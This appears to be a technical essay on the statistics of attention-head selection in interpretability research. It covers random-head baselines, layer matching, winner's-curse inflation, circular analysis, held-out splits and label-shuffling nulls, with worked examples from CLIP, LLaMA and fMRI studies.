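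A researcher using a single random set could have reached opposite conclusions about selection, depending on the test. Kadir and Sonntag point out that the two 2026 studies whose selection methods they borrowed each used only one random set. *Gaze Heads*, by Gandikota and Bau, compared its steering results with one draw of 100 heads from layers 20 to 35. Park and colleagues, who tested "visual retrieval heads" by masking, used one draw of 20. In Kadir and Sonntag's own supplementary steering test, the single random set reached 73% of the selected score, which makes selection look nearly worthless. On eight other benchmarks, again with one draw per selection, three of the four random sets scored between −0.10 and −0.14 while the matching selected sets scored 0.22 to 0.29, which makes selection look very effective.

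In the steering results for comics, object questions and the last token, p is 1.00 because the selected set scored below all 20 random sets, not because it scored about the same as them. Steering the selected heads pushed the model away from the chosen picture, whereas steering random heads from the same layers usually pushed it towards the picture. The rerun with 100 random sets gave almost the same numbers (−0.272 against an average of 0.271), and 99 of the 100 scored above the selected set. A two-sided test on the rerun would give a p-value of about 0.04, which would not be significant after correction for the 12 settings. Still, selection may affect steering even though no selection steers *better* than random heads.

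The masking results are much clearer. All four selections based on the question's tokens beat every random set, and none of the four based on the last token did. Two of the question-token selections also used object questions. They scored 17.5 and 19.2 standard deviations above the average of their 250 random sets, and they are the only two results that remain significant after the correction. General damage to the model doesn't explain the effect for photos, because masking three whole layers or 400 random heads gave scores of at most 0.025, compared with about 0.125 for the selected 100.

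An important caveat to the steering result is that the steering was very strong. Steering adds a number to a head's attention scores before the model converts them into weights, and Kadir and Sonntag used the default from earlier work, 10,000. The conversion is exponential, so at that strength a head puts practically all its weight on the chosen picture and almost none on anything else, including the question. They also ran a pilot at weaker strengths on 200 items in four of the settings. At a strength of 3, a head's weight on the chosen picture rises about 20-fold relative to the text and 400-fold relative to the other pictures.

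In that pilot, the two selections with the highest masking scores steered the model very well, scoring 0.869 and 0.789. Their random sets averaged −0.103 and 0.204, and none exceeded 0.35. A third selection also beat all its random sets, but the fourth did not. With only five random sets per setting, p could not go below 0.167. The pilot still produced the largest steering gaps in the study, which suggests that the null result may be specific to very strong steering. An extreme setting may override whatever distinguished the selected heads.

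### Twenty draws on CLIP and one on larger models

In *Label-Free Localization and Test-Time Suppression of CLIP's Typographic Circuits*, Liu, Ye and colleagues (2026) found a case where selected heads do better than random ones, though by less than the average suggests. CLIP matches images with text descriptions, and words written in an image easily cause it to mislabel that image. For example, it labels a photo of a cat as a goose if the word "Goose" has been added to the photo. Liu and colleagues looked for heads that respond to such text and, in those heads, stopped the token that summarises the image from attending to any part of the picture.

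For each of five CLIP models, they repeated this with 20 random sets of the same size, drawn from the last fifth of the layers. This prevents large differences in depth between the random and selected heads, but the random sets don't have the same number of heads in each layer as the selected set. The table gives the change in accuracy on images with misleading text, in percentage points.

| CLIP model | Selected | Random, mean (SD) | Random, worst to best |
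|---|---|---|---|
| B/16 | 18.6 | −5.1 (12.4) | −35.9 to 11.8 |
| L/14 | 14.6 | −0.8 (12.7) | −45.3 to 11.7 |
| H/14 | 23.3 | 7.9 (7.0) | −14.1 to 16.5 |
| g/14 | 18.5 | 4.8 (9.5) | −19.5 to 16.4 |
| bigG/14 | 12.8 | −3.7 (17.0) | −45.6 to 12.6 |

The selected heads beat the best random set in all five models. The p-value for a single model is 0.048, and if the models were independent, the probability of this happening in all five by chance would be about one in four million. The models have similar designs and training data, so they aren't fully independent, but the pattern is still strong evidence for the selection. A separate test adds some doubt, because on other held-out images the same method gained only 14.9 points for H/14, less than the 16.5 points gained by the best random set here.

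For bigG/14, the excess over the random mean is 16.5 points, but the margin over the best random set is 0.2. Some random sets pull the mean down because they badly damage the model. One of them lowers its score on ordinary images without added text by 54 points. Much of the excess may therefore come from avoiding heads the model needs. When random scores are this skewed, the median or the full range is a better guide than the mean.

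Liu and colleagues also switched off text-reading heads in the image encoders of larger vision-language models, this time comparing them with a single random set from the same layers. Each difficulty level had 3,166 questions. On the easy and medium levels, switching off the selected heads or the random heads changed the number of correct answers by similar amounts, with a difference of at most five. On the hard level, switching off the selected heads gave 28 more correct answers than switching off the random ones, a difference of 0.9 percentage points. Liu and colleagues do not claim that their selection is better in these models, which seems right given how much the random sets for CLIP varied.

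### When a layer runs short of heads

Layer matching only works if each layer has enough unselected heads. The reasoning model in *Thought Anchors* has 40 heads in each layer. If a selection took 25 heads from one layer, only 15 would remain, too few to draw a random set of 25. A selection of 20 would leave exactly one possible set. A selection of 19 would leave 210 possible sets, but any two of them would share at least 17 heads, so the random draws would differ little from each other.

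Smaller selections cause a milder version of the same problem. Suppose a selection takes a share *f* of every layer and is really no better than chance. If its heads happen to score high, the heads left behind must score lower, which widens the gap. The random sets also overlap more as the pool shrinks, which narrows their spread. For scores that average over heads, the two effects combine neatly. The excess divided by the standard deviation of the random sets should vary with a standard deviation of 1 under pure chance, but instead it varies with a standard deviation of about

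$$\frac{1}{\sqrt{1-2f}}$$

For a selection of 9% of the heads, as in Kadir and Sonntag's study, this is 1.10 and hardly matters. It is 1.73 for a third of the heads and 2.24 for 40%. If the scores follow a bell curve, a worthless selection of 40% of the heads would score higher than 95% of its random sets about 23% of the time, instead of the expected 5%.

The remedy is to use different pools for the two calculations. The excess is best measured with the selected heads left out, for the reasons given earlier. The p-value should come from random sets that can include selected heads, as Huang's did, because the selected set is then interchangeable with the others under the null hypothesis. If a selection takes more than half of a layer, only random sets that can include selected heads can be matched by layer, and a smaller *k* may be better.

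### Whether matching can be too strict

Matching the random heads to the selected heads on a feature removes that feature's contribution from the measured excess. This helps if the feature is a nuisance, but not if it is what makes the selected heads important. Suppose the model relies on certain heads because they attend to the object named in the question. They would show no excess over other heads that attend to the object just as much. This result would mean that the control heads are equally important, but it could be misread as evidence that none of the heads are important.

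If a probe selected the heads, comparing them with random heads matched on probe accuracy would make the decoding excess about zero by construction. Whether to match on output size is harder to judge, because a large output may have nothing to do with the concept, or it may be how the head gives the concept enough weight to affect the answer.

Even layer matching can remove something of interest. If only the middle layers encode a concept, then finding those layers is part of what the probes achieved. Reporting both pools keeps this information, because the excess over any heads splits into two parts:

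$$S(A) - \bar{S}_{\text{any}} = \left[S(A) - \bar{S}_{\text{layer}}\right] + \left[\bar{S}_{\text{layer}} - \bar{S}_{\text{any}}\right]$$

The first bracket is the benefit of choosing particular heads within the layers, and the second is the benefit of choosing those layers. In the last row of Kadir and Sonntag's table, the steering score is 0.148 for the selected heads, 0.147 for random heads from the same layers and 0.132 for random heads from any layer. Of the total excess of 0.016, 0.001 therefore comes from the choice of heads and 0.015 from the choice of layers. Both random averages are uncertain by more than 0.1, so neither part is distinguishable from zero.

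Kadir and Sonntag matched random heads to the selected heads on attention to the whole image, not on attention to the target picture, which was the basis of the selection. This was sensible, and every selection that beat its layer-matched sets on masking also beat its attention-matched sets. However, the match was only rough. The selected heads gave three to six times as much attention to images as the layer-matched random heads did. A layer of 32 heads split into five bands has about six heads per band, so a selection can easily include every head in the top band and leave none for comparison.

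They also masked the 100 heads with the most image attention in the whole model. If image attention explained the masking effect, these heads should have shown it at least as strongly, but they scored −0.002. This kind of test is often more informative than a matched comparison because it doesn't require spare heads that closely resemble the selected ones.

The copying heads in Pythia 160M are a harder case because one of the six matched features, how strongly a head directly raises the score of the repeated name, is close to the definition of a copying head. If the match were perfect, the control sets would copy about as well as the selected set. But replacing the outputs of the selected heads with their averages from other prompts helped the model far more than doing the same to any of the 200 control sets. On a stricter measure, which also includes a third, unrelated name, the improvement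 was 0.410 for the selected heads and at most 0.054 for the controls.

The selected heads may do something that the six features miss, or the matches may be poor. The selection takes four of the 12 heads in each of two layers. If those four are the only strong copiers in their layer, the most similar of the remaining eight may not be similar at all. Studies that match on features should report the average of each feature for the selected and control sets side by side, so readers can see how close the match was.

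*Copying Before Suppression* repeated the test on a second 160M model with the same design but a separate training run. The selected heads scored 0.319 on the main measure, and the best control set scored 0.316. On the stricter measure, the selected heads scored 0.240 and the best control set scored 0.250. Two of the 200 control sets scored at least as high as the selected heads on the stricter measure, which gives a p-value of 0.015. The paper describes this selection as unusual but not cleanly separated from the strongest alternatives. This doesn't show that the selected heads are a false discovery, because a control set that resembles them this closely and has the same effect may contain copying heads that the selection missed.

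## How picking the top k inflates the scores

If a researcher scores the selected heads on the same data used to select them, the comparison is unfair even when the random heads are well matched. Some of the selected heads ranked high because they happened to do well on those examples. The random heads had no such advantage, so the measured excess is too large.

Statisticians call this inflation the winner's curse. *A Flexible Defense Against the Winner's Curse* (Zrnic and Fithian, 2024) describes it as the upward bias that appears whenever someone picks the best of several noisy estimates and reports its value. Choosing the top *k* heads creates the same problem, with *k* selected estimates instead of one.

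### True score plus noise

The measured score of head *h* is the sum of two parts:

$$x_h = \theta_h + \varepsilon_h$$

Here $\theta_h$ is the true score, which for a probe is the accuracy it would reach on an unlimited supply of new examples. The noise $\varepsilon_h$ comes from which examples happen to be in the validation set. For a head picked in advance, the noise raises the score as often as it lowers it, and it averages zero.

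On the selection data, the measured excess is

$$E = \left(\bar\theta_A - \bar\theta_R\right) + \left(\bar\varepsilon_A - \bar\varepsilon_R\right)$$

where the bars are averages over the selected heads (*A*) and over many random sets (*R*). The first bracket is the true excess. A random draw ignores the scores, so $\bar\varepsilon_R$ is close to zero. The selected heads are there because $x_h$ was high, and a high $x_h$ can come from a good head or from a lucky one. Their average noise is therefore positive, and it goes straight into the measured excess. Drawing more random sets does nothing about it.

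### A thousand heads with no signal

The extreme case is a model in which no head carries any information about the concept. Take 1,024 heads and a validation set of 300 items, half of them true. Every probe is guessing, so every true accuracy is 50%. The standard error of a measured accuracy is

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.5 \times 0.5}{300}} = 0.029$$

or 2.9 percentage points. If the heads' errors are independent and roughly normal, the average of the top share *p* of them lies $\varphi(z)/p$ standard errors above the mean, where *z* is the cut-off that leaves a share *p* above it and φ is the height of the normal curve there. Sixteen heads out of 1,024 is a share of 1/64. The cut-off is 2.15 and the average is 0.0392/0.0156, or about 2.5 standard errors. The top 16 heads would therefore average about 57%. The best single head would be about 3.25 standard errors above chance, at 59%.

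The same calculation for other validation sets and selections gives these accuracies, all for heads that know nothing:

| Validation items | Standard error (points) | Top 48 average | Top 16 average | Best head |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 5.0 | 60.4% | 62.5% | 66.2% |
| 300 | 2.9 | 56.0% | 57.2% | 59.4% |
| 1,000 | 1.6 | 53.3% | 54.0% | 55.1% |
| 3,000 | 0.9 | 51.9% | 52.3% | 53.0% |

Ordinary significance tests won't detect this inflation. With 300 items, about 51 of the 1,024 useless heads would pass a one-sided test at the 5% level, including all of the top 16. Comparing the selected heads with random heads on the same data won't detect it either. Random sets of 16 would average 50% with a standard deviation of 0.7 points, so the selected set would be ten standard deviations above their mean. No other set of 16 heads can have a higher average on the data that ranked them, so the rank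 p-value is always as low as it can be, whether or not there is any signal.

The inflation is small next to some published scores. The ITI probes had about 1,180 validation pairs. With that many, the best of 1,024 useless heads would score nearly 5 points above chance. Li and colleagues' best head scored 27 points above the 56% that comes from always answering "false". Noise can't account for that margin, but it could account for a good part of a 60% score.

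### When every head answers the same items

The calculation assumes that the heads' errors are independent, which is never quite true because all heads are scored on the same validation items. If many of those items happen to be easy, most heads, including the random ones, score higher than they would on a typical set.

Hu and Tang (2026), in *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*, split the noise into a part shared by all candidates and a part specific to each. The shared part shifts every score by the same amount, so it doesn't affect the ranking, and subtracting the random heads' average from the selected heads' average cancels it. Only the individual part inflates the excess. If a share ρ of the noise variance is common to all heads, the inflation is $\sqrt{1-\rho}$ times what it would be with independent errors. For example, if half the variance is shared, the inflation for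 the top 16 falls from 7.2 points to 5.1.

Hu and Tang's candidates were instructions that a language model had rewritten, four at a time, to improve its own accuracy. In their data, the individual part made up roughly 44% to 60% of the noise variance. The figure may well differ for attention heads, but a researcher can estimate it from a table showing which items each head got right.

Near-duplicate heads can leave the inflation almost unchanged. Suppose the 1,024 heads were 64 groups of 16 identical heads. The top 16 would then be the luckiest group, with an expected score about 2.3 standard errors above chance, compared with 2.5 for independent heads. The selection would also look more convincing than it should, because all 16 heads would give the same result.

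Language model leaderboards show the size of this effect on real data with shared items. In *SOTA or Luck?*, Xu, Thomadsen and colleagues (2026) ranked models on half of each benchmark's tasks and rescored them on the other half. Across 14 benchmarks, the top-ranked model's score was off by 2.38 points on average. They also point out that selection lowers scores at the bottom of a ranking as well as raising them at the top. Comparing the best and worst heads on the selection data therefore doubles the bias, which would produce a gap of 14 points in the no-signal case.

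### How much of the excess survives on fresh data

Real heads differ, so only part of a measured excess is luck. Suppose the true scores vary across heads with variance $s^2$ around a mean μ, and the noise has variance $e^2$ and is unrelated to them. The best straight-line guess of a head's true score from its measured score has slope Cov(θ, x)/Var(x). The covariance is $s^2$, because the noise adds nothing to it, and the variance of the measured scores is $s^2 + e^2$. This gives

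$$\mathbb{E}[\theta_h \mid x_h] = \mu + \frac{s^2}{s^2+e^2}\,(x_h - \mu)$$

The fraction is the shrinkage factor. It is the share of the variance in measured scores that comes from real differences between heads, and it is also the share of the measured excess that should remain on fresh data. (The shared noise drops out, so $e^2$ here needs only the individual part.)

If the heads' true scores vary as much as the measurement noise, half of the top heads' excess disappears on new items. With 300 items, the true scores and the noise would each have a standard deviation of 2.9 points, and the measured scores would have a standard deviation of 4.1. The top 16 heads would score 10.2 points above the average head on the items used to select them, but 5.1 points above it on new items. With 1,200 items and the same true spread, the noise variance falls to a quarter and 80% of the excess remains.

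A researcher can estimate the factor without new data, from the variance of the measured scores across all heads minus the variance that noise alone would produce. Hu and Tang tested this kind of estimate against 600 held-out items. When they selected on 16 items, the winner's real advantage over the other candidates was between 1% and 51% of its measured advantage, depending on the setting. In runs where they estimated the factor from the loop's own scores, shrinking the winners' advantages brought their average within 0.6 points of the held-out value, versus 5.0 points without shrinking, but the estimate from any single run was imprecise.

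The formula also assumes that true scores follow a bell curve. In Hu and Tang's data, a few rewrites scored very badly, which widened the spread without making the good ones easier to tell apart, so the formula shrank the winners' scores too little. Probe accuracies often have the opposite shape, with most heads near chance and a few far above it. Applying one shrinkage factor to every head would then lower the scores of those few too much.

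### Double dipping in brain imaging

Neuroscientists debated this problem more than a decade before anyone ranked attention heads. A functional MRI scan measures activity in around 100,000 small cubes of brain tissue, called voxels, and researchers usually analyse a subset that responds to the condition of interest. In *Circular analysis in systems neuroscience* (2009), Kriegeskorte, Simmons and colleagues objected to what they called double dipping, using the same data to select the voxels and then to analyse them.

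Their first example closely resembles the problem with heads. Volunteers looked at pictures of objects and judged whether each object was either animate or pleasant, depending on the task. The team used all the scanning runs to select voxels whose responses differed between any two conditions. They then split the data, training a classifier on the odd-numbered runs and testing it on the even ones. The classifier identified both the type of judgment and the kind of object shown with over 90% accuracy.

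They then ran the same analysis on random numbers and got equivalent results. The classifier's training and test data were separate, but the voxels had been chosen partly because their noise happened to show the same pattern in both. When the team selected voxels without using the test runs, accuracy on the random numbers fell to chance. In the real data, accuracy for the type of object fell to about 75%, which reflected a real effect. Accuracy for the judgment fell to chance, so that finding had come entirely from the selection.

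Scores are also inflated when a researcher ranks heads on a whole dataset and then trains new probes on the top k with a proper train-test split, because the test examples were already used to choose the heads.

Selecting on one measure and testing on another may not remove the inflation. In a second example, Kriegeskorte and colleagues simulated a brain region that responded equally to conditions A and B and not at all to D. They chose voxels by the difference between A and D, then tested for a difference between A and B. At the 5% level, the test falsely found one in 20 of 100 simulations, because noise that raised a voxel's reading in condition A also made that voxel more likely to be chosen. In *Everything you never wanted to know about circular analysis*, Kriegeskorte, Lindquist and colleagues (2010) count an analysis as circular if it selects data for showing the effect of interest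 "or a related effect". Ranking heads by ablation damage on a set of prompts and then steering them on those same prompts could fall under this definition.

Of 134 functional MRI papers published in five leading journals in 2008, 57 contained at least one circular analysis, and another 20 didn't give enough detail to tell. Kriegeskorte and colleagues did not conclude that the papers' main claims were wrong, since the distortion may often have been small or irrelevant to those claims.

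### Separate data for fitting, selecting and scoring

The simplest remedy is to divide the labelled examples into three parts. With 1,500 statements, a researcher might fit the probes on 900, rank the heads on 300, and use the last 300 to score both the selected heads and the random ones. In the no-signal case, the top 16 heads would score 57% on the second part and 50% on the third. The parts must not share anything that a probe could recognise, so all answers to one question belong in the same part. *Counting on Thinking* (Xue, Wilson and Xiong, 2026), a study of how models count letters across a conversation, likewise uses separate blocks of conversations to choose the heads that respond to the letters.

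The same data can be used to fit the probes and select the heads without biasing the final score, as long as the scoring data are used for neither. But a probe with 128 weights will fit some of the noise in its training labels, so ranking heads by training accuracy partly favors those where the noise is easiest to fit. This makes the selection worse than it would be if the heads were ranked on separate data.

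Splitting the items leaves fewer for ranking, so the chosen heads are less accurate on average. Suppose the heads' true accuracies have a standard deviation of 2.9 points and 600 items are available. Ranking on all 600 would find 16 heads that are truly 5.9 points better than average but measure 8.9 points better. Ranking on 300 and scoring on the other 300 would find heads that are truly 5.1 points better, and their measured advantage would also average 5.1 points. Splitting therefore lowers the true accuracy of the chosen heads by 0.8 points and removes a 3-point overestimate.

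Whether that trade is worth making depends on the aim. *Valuing Winners* (Berman, Zhang and Zhao, 2026) distinguishes how good the chosen option is from how much was lost by not choosing the best one. It finds that the ordinary estimate from all the data works best for choosing well. Someone who only wants to steer a model should therefore rank heads on all the data, while someone who wants to claim that the heads are special needs the split.

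### Nested cross-validation

When data are scarce, cross-validation lets every example take a turn in the scoring set. The procedure has an outer loop for scoring and an inner one for selecting:

1. Divide the examples into five folds and set one aside.
2. Within the other four, fit and validate probes for all heads by ordinary cross-validation, and pick the top *k*.
3. Refit the probes of the selected and random heads on all four folds, and score them on the fold set aside.
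4. Repeat with each of the other folds set aside, and average the five excesses.

Kriegeskorte and colleagues stress that the selection has to be repeated in every fold. Selecting once on all the data and cross-validating only the probes would again produce the 90% accuracy on random numbers.

With five inner and five outer folds, the selection takes 25,600 probe fits for 1,024 heads. That is practical for logistic regressions on stored activations, but not if each score requires the model to generate text. The result is also harder to describe, because each fold may select different heads and the average excess therefore measures the selection procedure rather than a particular set of heads. The five estimates share most of their training data, so the spread between them understates the uncertainty.

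### Shuffling the labels and selecting again

Another approach is to leave the inflation in place and measure how large it would be without any signal. The researcher shuffles the true and false labels, fits new probes on all the heads, ranks them, keeps the top *k*, and records the excess exactly as in the real analysis. Repeating this a few hundred times shows how much excess the procedure produces by chance. In the example with 300 items, the shuffled runs would average about 57%, so a score of 57% with the real labels would no longer look impressive. The heads keep their actual activations, which preserves the correlations between them, so the researcher doesn't have to assume that the heads are independent.

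A researcher has to shuffle the labels before selecting the heads. If they shuffle the labels only for the 16 heads already chosen, the probes on those heads will score about 50%, and 57% will again look like a real effect. The shuffle should also preserve the structure of the data. For example, if the real probes could learn to recognise questions, the researcher should shuffle labels only among answers to the same question.

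Running 200 shuffles on 1,024 heads takes about 205,000 probe fits. For steering, each shuffle would also produce new heads and directions, and testing them all on the running model is rarely practical.

Subtracting the shuffled excess from the real one overcorrects when some heads are truly better than others. Fewer of the top k places then depend on luck, so the inflation is smaller than in the shuffled runs. For example, if the true spread equaled the noise, the shuffled runs would give an excess of 7.2 points and the real selection 10.2. Subtracting would leave 3.0 points, but the true excess would be 5.1.

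Passing the test only rules out the hypothesis that no head has any signal, which is much easier than showing that the selected heads beat random ones. In Quirke's study, 441 of 468 measurements of structure in the activations exceeded the 95th percentile of a shuffled-label null, even though the selected heads had no decoding advantage over random ones.

### Correcting the estimate or the interval

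Some corrections use all the data for both selection and scoring. Xu and colleagues estimate the inflation with a bootstrap, which treats the observed items as the whole population. For heads, this would mean making about 170 random draws with replacement from the 300 items, ranking the heads again on this smaller sample, and checking how far the new top 16's scores on the sample exceed their scores on the full 300. The average excess over thousands of samples, scaled down for the smaller sample size, is the estimated inflation. Each drawn item keeps the results of all heads, so the method preserves the correlations between heads, and the probes need no refitting. On the leaderboards, it cut the average error in the top score from 2.38 points to 0.73. The theory behind it covers a fixed number of models and a growing number of tasks, so it is less certain to hold with three times as many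 heads as items.

Zrnic and Fithian correct the confidence interval but don't change the estimate. In the example, the usual 95% interval for one head extends 5.7 points either way. The more cautious Bonferroni correction divides the 5% risk of error equally among all 1,024 heads, which widens the interval to 11.7 points either way. Zrnic and Fithian's method gives an interval between these two widths. It assigns most of the 5% to heads that scored high enough that they could have been selected, so the interval narrows towards the uncorrected one when the selected heads score far above the rest. The method is valid however the heads' errors are related.

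With 1,024 heads and 300 items, this flexibility would not help. The simplest version of the method keeps the interval at the full Bonferroni width unless some head scores more than four times the Bonferroni margin below the last selected head, a gap of 47 points here. At full width, a selected head would need to score about 62% for its interval to exclude chance. With 3,000 items, the required gap falls to 15 points and the method can start to help. A version that models the correlations between heads can give narrower intervals.

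The drawback of these intervals is therefore their width. A fresh set of 300 items gives an ordinary interval of 5.7 points for any head chosen beforehand, which is about half as wide. Berman and colleagues found a similar trade-off in simulated experiments that mostly compared two options. None of the corrections was best in every case. Selecting on one part of the data and estimating on another, then swapping the parts, removed the most bias when the options were nearly equal. The uncorrected estimate did best when the options were far apart, because there was little bias to remove and every correction adds variance.

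### Other choices that select

Ranking the heads is the most visible selection, but a researcher may also try several values of *k*, restrict the search to certain layers, tune the steering strength, measure both accuracy and log-probability, or run several random seeds. Reporting only the best result is a second selection, which can inflate the score further.

Hu and Tang give the expected maximum when equally good options are compared using scores with independent errors. On average, the best-scoring of four options looks 1.03 standard errors better than it is, and the best of 16 looks 1.77 better. Testing four values of *k* with four steering strengths gives 16 options. Their errors will be strongly correlated, so the real inflation is smaller, but it adds to the inflation from ranking the heads. Tuning can also bias the comparison with random heads. If the researcher picks the strength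 that suits the selected heads and uses it for the random heads too, only the selected heads benefit from the tuning.

Choosing layers after seeing where the scores peak closely resembles a common practice in research on the brain's electrical and magnetic activity. Researchers often look at the recorded signal before choosing which time window to analyse. Bowman, Brooks and colleagues (2020), in *Breaking the circularity in circular analyses*, treat this as a hidden form of multiple comparisons, because every window the researchers might have chosen was in effect a test.

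How much such choices can matter is clear from Mahale (2026), in *Explanation Multiplicity*, which covers 15,840 combinations of settings for finding circuits in GPT-2 small. A circuit here is a set of connections between heads and MLPs that seems to produce a behaviour, in this case picking the right name in a sentence. Fewer than half of the combinations yielded a circuit. Mahale turned each circuit into a standard statement about its size and the part of the model it mainly occupies, then counted how often two combinations gave different statements:

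| Setting held fixed | Pairs that disagree |
|---|---|
| None | 73.2% |
| Evaluation metric | 59.4% |
| Ablation method | 70.1% |
| Discovery objective | 70.2% |
| Size threshold | 70.7% |
| Type of altered prompt | 70.9% |
| Prompt wording | 72.3% |
| Seed (which prompts are sampled) | 73.1% |

The most common conclusion placed the behaviour in the early layers, and the second most common placed it in the late layers. The circuits were more consistent with each other than random circuits of the same size, but a researcher who could try several metrics and report one would have had a wide choice of conclusions. These results come from one small model and one task, and circuits of connections are less constrained than a ranked list of heads.

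The seed mattered least in Mahale's grid, but it can change which heads are selected. *Causal Localization of Evidence Effects in Transformers* (2026) lists the heads selected in four settings. Three settings gave identical sets for all five seeds. In the fourth, the sets for three seeds contained eight, seven and six heads, and only five heads appeared in all three.

Held-out data protect against these choices only if the researcher makes all of them before looking at the held-out scores. If the researcher looks at the scoring set and then adjusts something, that set becomes selection data. Hu and Tang's loops are an extreme case because they reused one selection set for up to 20 rounds. In their pre-registered runs, the final score was 13 to 20 points too high with 16 items and 1 to 5 points too high with 256. Scoring the first and last instructions on 64 untouched items removed the average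 bias, but single estimates were still off by about 6 points.

Huang avoided this problem when the first test of task specificity fell just short of significance. Huang committed in advance to a single larger rerun and reported its weaker result, rather than trying other control tasks or thresholds.

### What a stable ranking rules out

To check that noise didn't decide the ranking, some studies rank the heads twice, on separate examples, and show that the two rankings agree. This is a good test because luck on one set of examples doesn't carry over to another, so rankings decided by noise would be unrelated. When the two sets of examples are the same size, the correlation between the heads' scores on them estimates the shrinkage factor.

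High agreement is common. Huang's two halves correlated at 0.974. *Inherited Heads* (2026), which studies how audio language models keep track of speakers, recovered 94 of its top 100 heads on new items in the one model where it tested this. The paper says that stability does not establish a mechanism without evidence of a specific causal role, and it bases no claim on this stability.

Any lasting property of a head will produce a stable ranking. Ablating heads with large outputs, for example, will do more damage than ablating others, both on one set of prompts and on the next. Agreement between the two rankings shows that the heads differ in some lasting way, but that difference may have little to do with the concept.

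A ranking can also be stable when the heads differ only slightly. Suppose all the heads in a model have true accuracies near 80%, with a standard deviation of one point. With 10,000 items, the standard error is 0.4 points and the shrinkage factor is 0.86, so two independent rankings would agree closely. The top 16 heads would still beat the average head by only about 2.3 points on fresh data. Conversely, if a hundred heads are equally good and the rest are useless, the top 16 will change with every sample, yet each selection's true accuracy will be well above that of random heads.

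## When random heads decode the concept almost as well

*HalluTracer* reports that its method predicted truthfulness almost as well when a random head replaced the best head in each layer.

### Why one label reaches most heads

All the heads in a layer read the same residual stream. If earlier layers have written something there that differs between true and false statements, every head in the next layer has access to it. In LLaMA-7B, a head converts the 4,096 numbers at each token position into 128. If true statements shift the stream in a particular direction, a head loses all trace of the shift only if none of its 128 outputs depends on that direction, which is unlikely by chance.

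A probe fitted to those 128 numbers may then recover the label whatever the head normally does. For example, the output of a head that mostly tracks punctuation could still contain information about truthfulness. Heads can differ in how well a probe can decode the label, though, because some attend mainly to tokens that don't yet contain information about it, and others pass on so much unrelated variation that the label is hard to recover.

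If the heads are copying from a shared source, a probe on that source should do about as well as a probe on a head. *HalluTracer* tested this in five models by fitting probes to the whole residual stream at each layer instead of selecting heads. These probes were within half a point of the selected heads on two datasets and about two points better on the third.

### One random head per layer

The head-selection test covers three models and three datasets. HaluEval2 spans five subject areas, TrueFalse has statements about seven kinds of entity, and HELM has text from six language models. In each layer, the team fitted a probe to every head and kept the head whose probe had the highest AUROC on the training data. AUROC is the probability that a classifier scores a random positive example above a random negative one, so guessing gives 50%. The team then averaged the scores of the 28 or 32 selected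 probes into one prediction and evaluated it with five-fold cross-validation, keeping each question in a single fold.

The random version averages 50 draws, each with one randomly chosen head per layer. A third version uses the lowest-ranked head in every layer. The excess is in AUROC points and is taken directly from the paper, so it can differ by 0.1 from the difference between the rounded scores.

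| Model and dataset | Best heads (%) | Random heads (%) | Worst heads (%) | Excess |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B, HaluEval2 | 80.8 | 80.4 | 78.7 | 0.4 |
| Llama-2-7B, TrueFalse | 95.4 | 94.7 | 91.7 | 0.7 |
| Llama-2-7B, HELM | 88.3 | 88.0 | 87.0 | 0.3 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, HaluEval2 | 83.9 | 83.3 | 82.0 | 0.5 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, TrueFalse | 97.5 | 97.2 | 96.2 | 0.3 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, HELM | 89.2 | 88.9 | 88.1 | 0.4 |
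| Qwen2.5-7B, HaluEval2 | 82.2 | 81.9 | 81.1 | 0.3 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, TrueFalse | 97.4 | 97.1 | 96.2 | 0.3 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, HELM | 88.4 | 88.0 | 87.9 | 0.4 |

The excess is between 0.3 and 0.7 points. According to the paper's text, every gap is within half a point, but its table shows a larger gap for Llama-2-7B on TrueFalse. Random heads keep at least 98% of the selected heads' advantage over chance. Even the worst heads score at least 78.7%.

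Comparing the best heads with the worst would have made selection look more useful. For Llama-2-7B on TrueFalse, that gap is 3.7 points, five times the excess over random heads. TrueFalse scores are also close to 100%, which makes differences look small. An AUROC of 94.7% instead of 95.4% means that about 15% more pairs are ranked in the wrong order. For the same model on HaluEval2, the gap means only 2% more.

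Each version uses one head from every layer, so the test doesn't measure the benefit of choosing good layers, which a ranking of all heads in the model would include. Layers do seem to matter somewhat, since the second half of Qwen2.5-7B gave better predictions than the first half.

### A spread in unclear units

The paper gives a standard deviation for each random score, such as "88.0 ± .016" for Llama-2-7B on HELM. The score is a percentage, but if the .016 were a fraction, like the gaps in the same table, it would mean 1.6 points. Random choices of heads could hardly produce a standard deviation that large, because replacing the best head with the worst in all 32 layers lowers the score by only 1.3 points.

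If the layers contribute about equally, swapping the best head for the worst in one layer changes the result by 1.3/32, or 0.04 points. The range of 32 values is typically about four standard deviations, so a random choice in one layer has a standard deviation of about 0.01 points. Across 32 independent choices, the standard deviation grows by a factor of √32, to about 0.06 points. By this rough estimate, reading the printed figure as 0.016 points would make it too small.

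The printed spread is also smallest on TrueFalse, where the choice of heads matters most in Llama-2-7B. This spread probably includes variation between cross-validation folds, so dividing the excess by it would be meaningless. An excess of 0.3 points would be about five standard deviations using the rough estimate. The selected heads scored higher in all nine comparisons, so their advantage, though tiny, is probably real.

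### How much the heads agree

To explain the small gap, *HalluTracer* measured how similar the probes' predictions are within a layer, using the HaluEval2 data:

| Model | Heads per layer | Mean correlation between heads | Effective rank |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 32 | 0.65 | 5.7 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 32 | 0.74 | 3.7 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 28 | 0.75 | 3.5 |

Probe scores from two heads can correlate simply because both tend to be higher for true statements. That alone would produce a correlation of only about 0.2 between probes with an AUROC of 75%. The scores must therefore also correlate within each class, so the probes misclassify many of the same statements.

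Effective rank measures roughly how many separate patterns of variation there are among the heads. It is 1 if all 32 probes give the same predictions up to scale, and 32 if their predictions are uncorrelated. In between, it depends on how the total variation divides among the independent patterns in the correlation matrix (its eigenvectors). If pattern *i* accounts for a share $p_i$ of the variation, the effective rank is

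$$\exp\left(-\sum_i p_i \ln p_i\right)$$

An effective rank of 3.7 means that the variation is as concentrated as if 3.7 equally strong patterns produced it. A single truth signal can produce nearly the same number, so this value doesn't show that the layer contains about four separate signals. Suppose 32 heads all share one signal, each adds its own independent noise, and every pair correlates at 0.74. The shared pattern then accounts for 75% of the variation and the other 31 patterns for 0.8% each, which gives an effective rank of 4.2. The same calculation gives 6.1 for Llama-2-7B and 3.8 for Qwen. The measured values are only slightly lower, so effective rank adds little information beyond the correlations.

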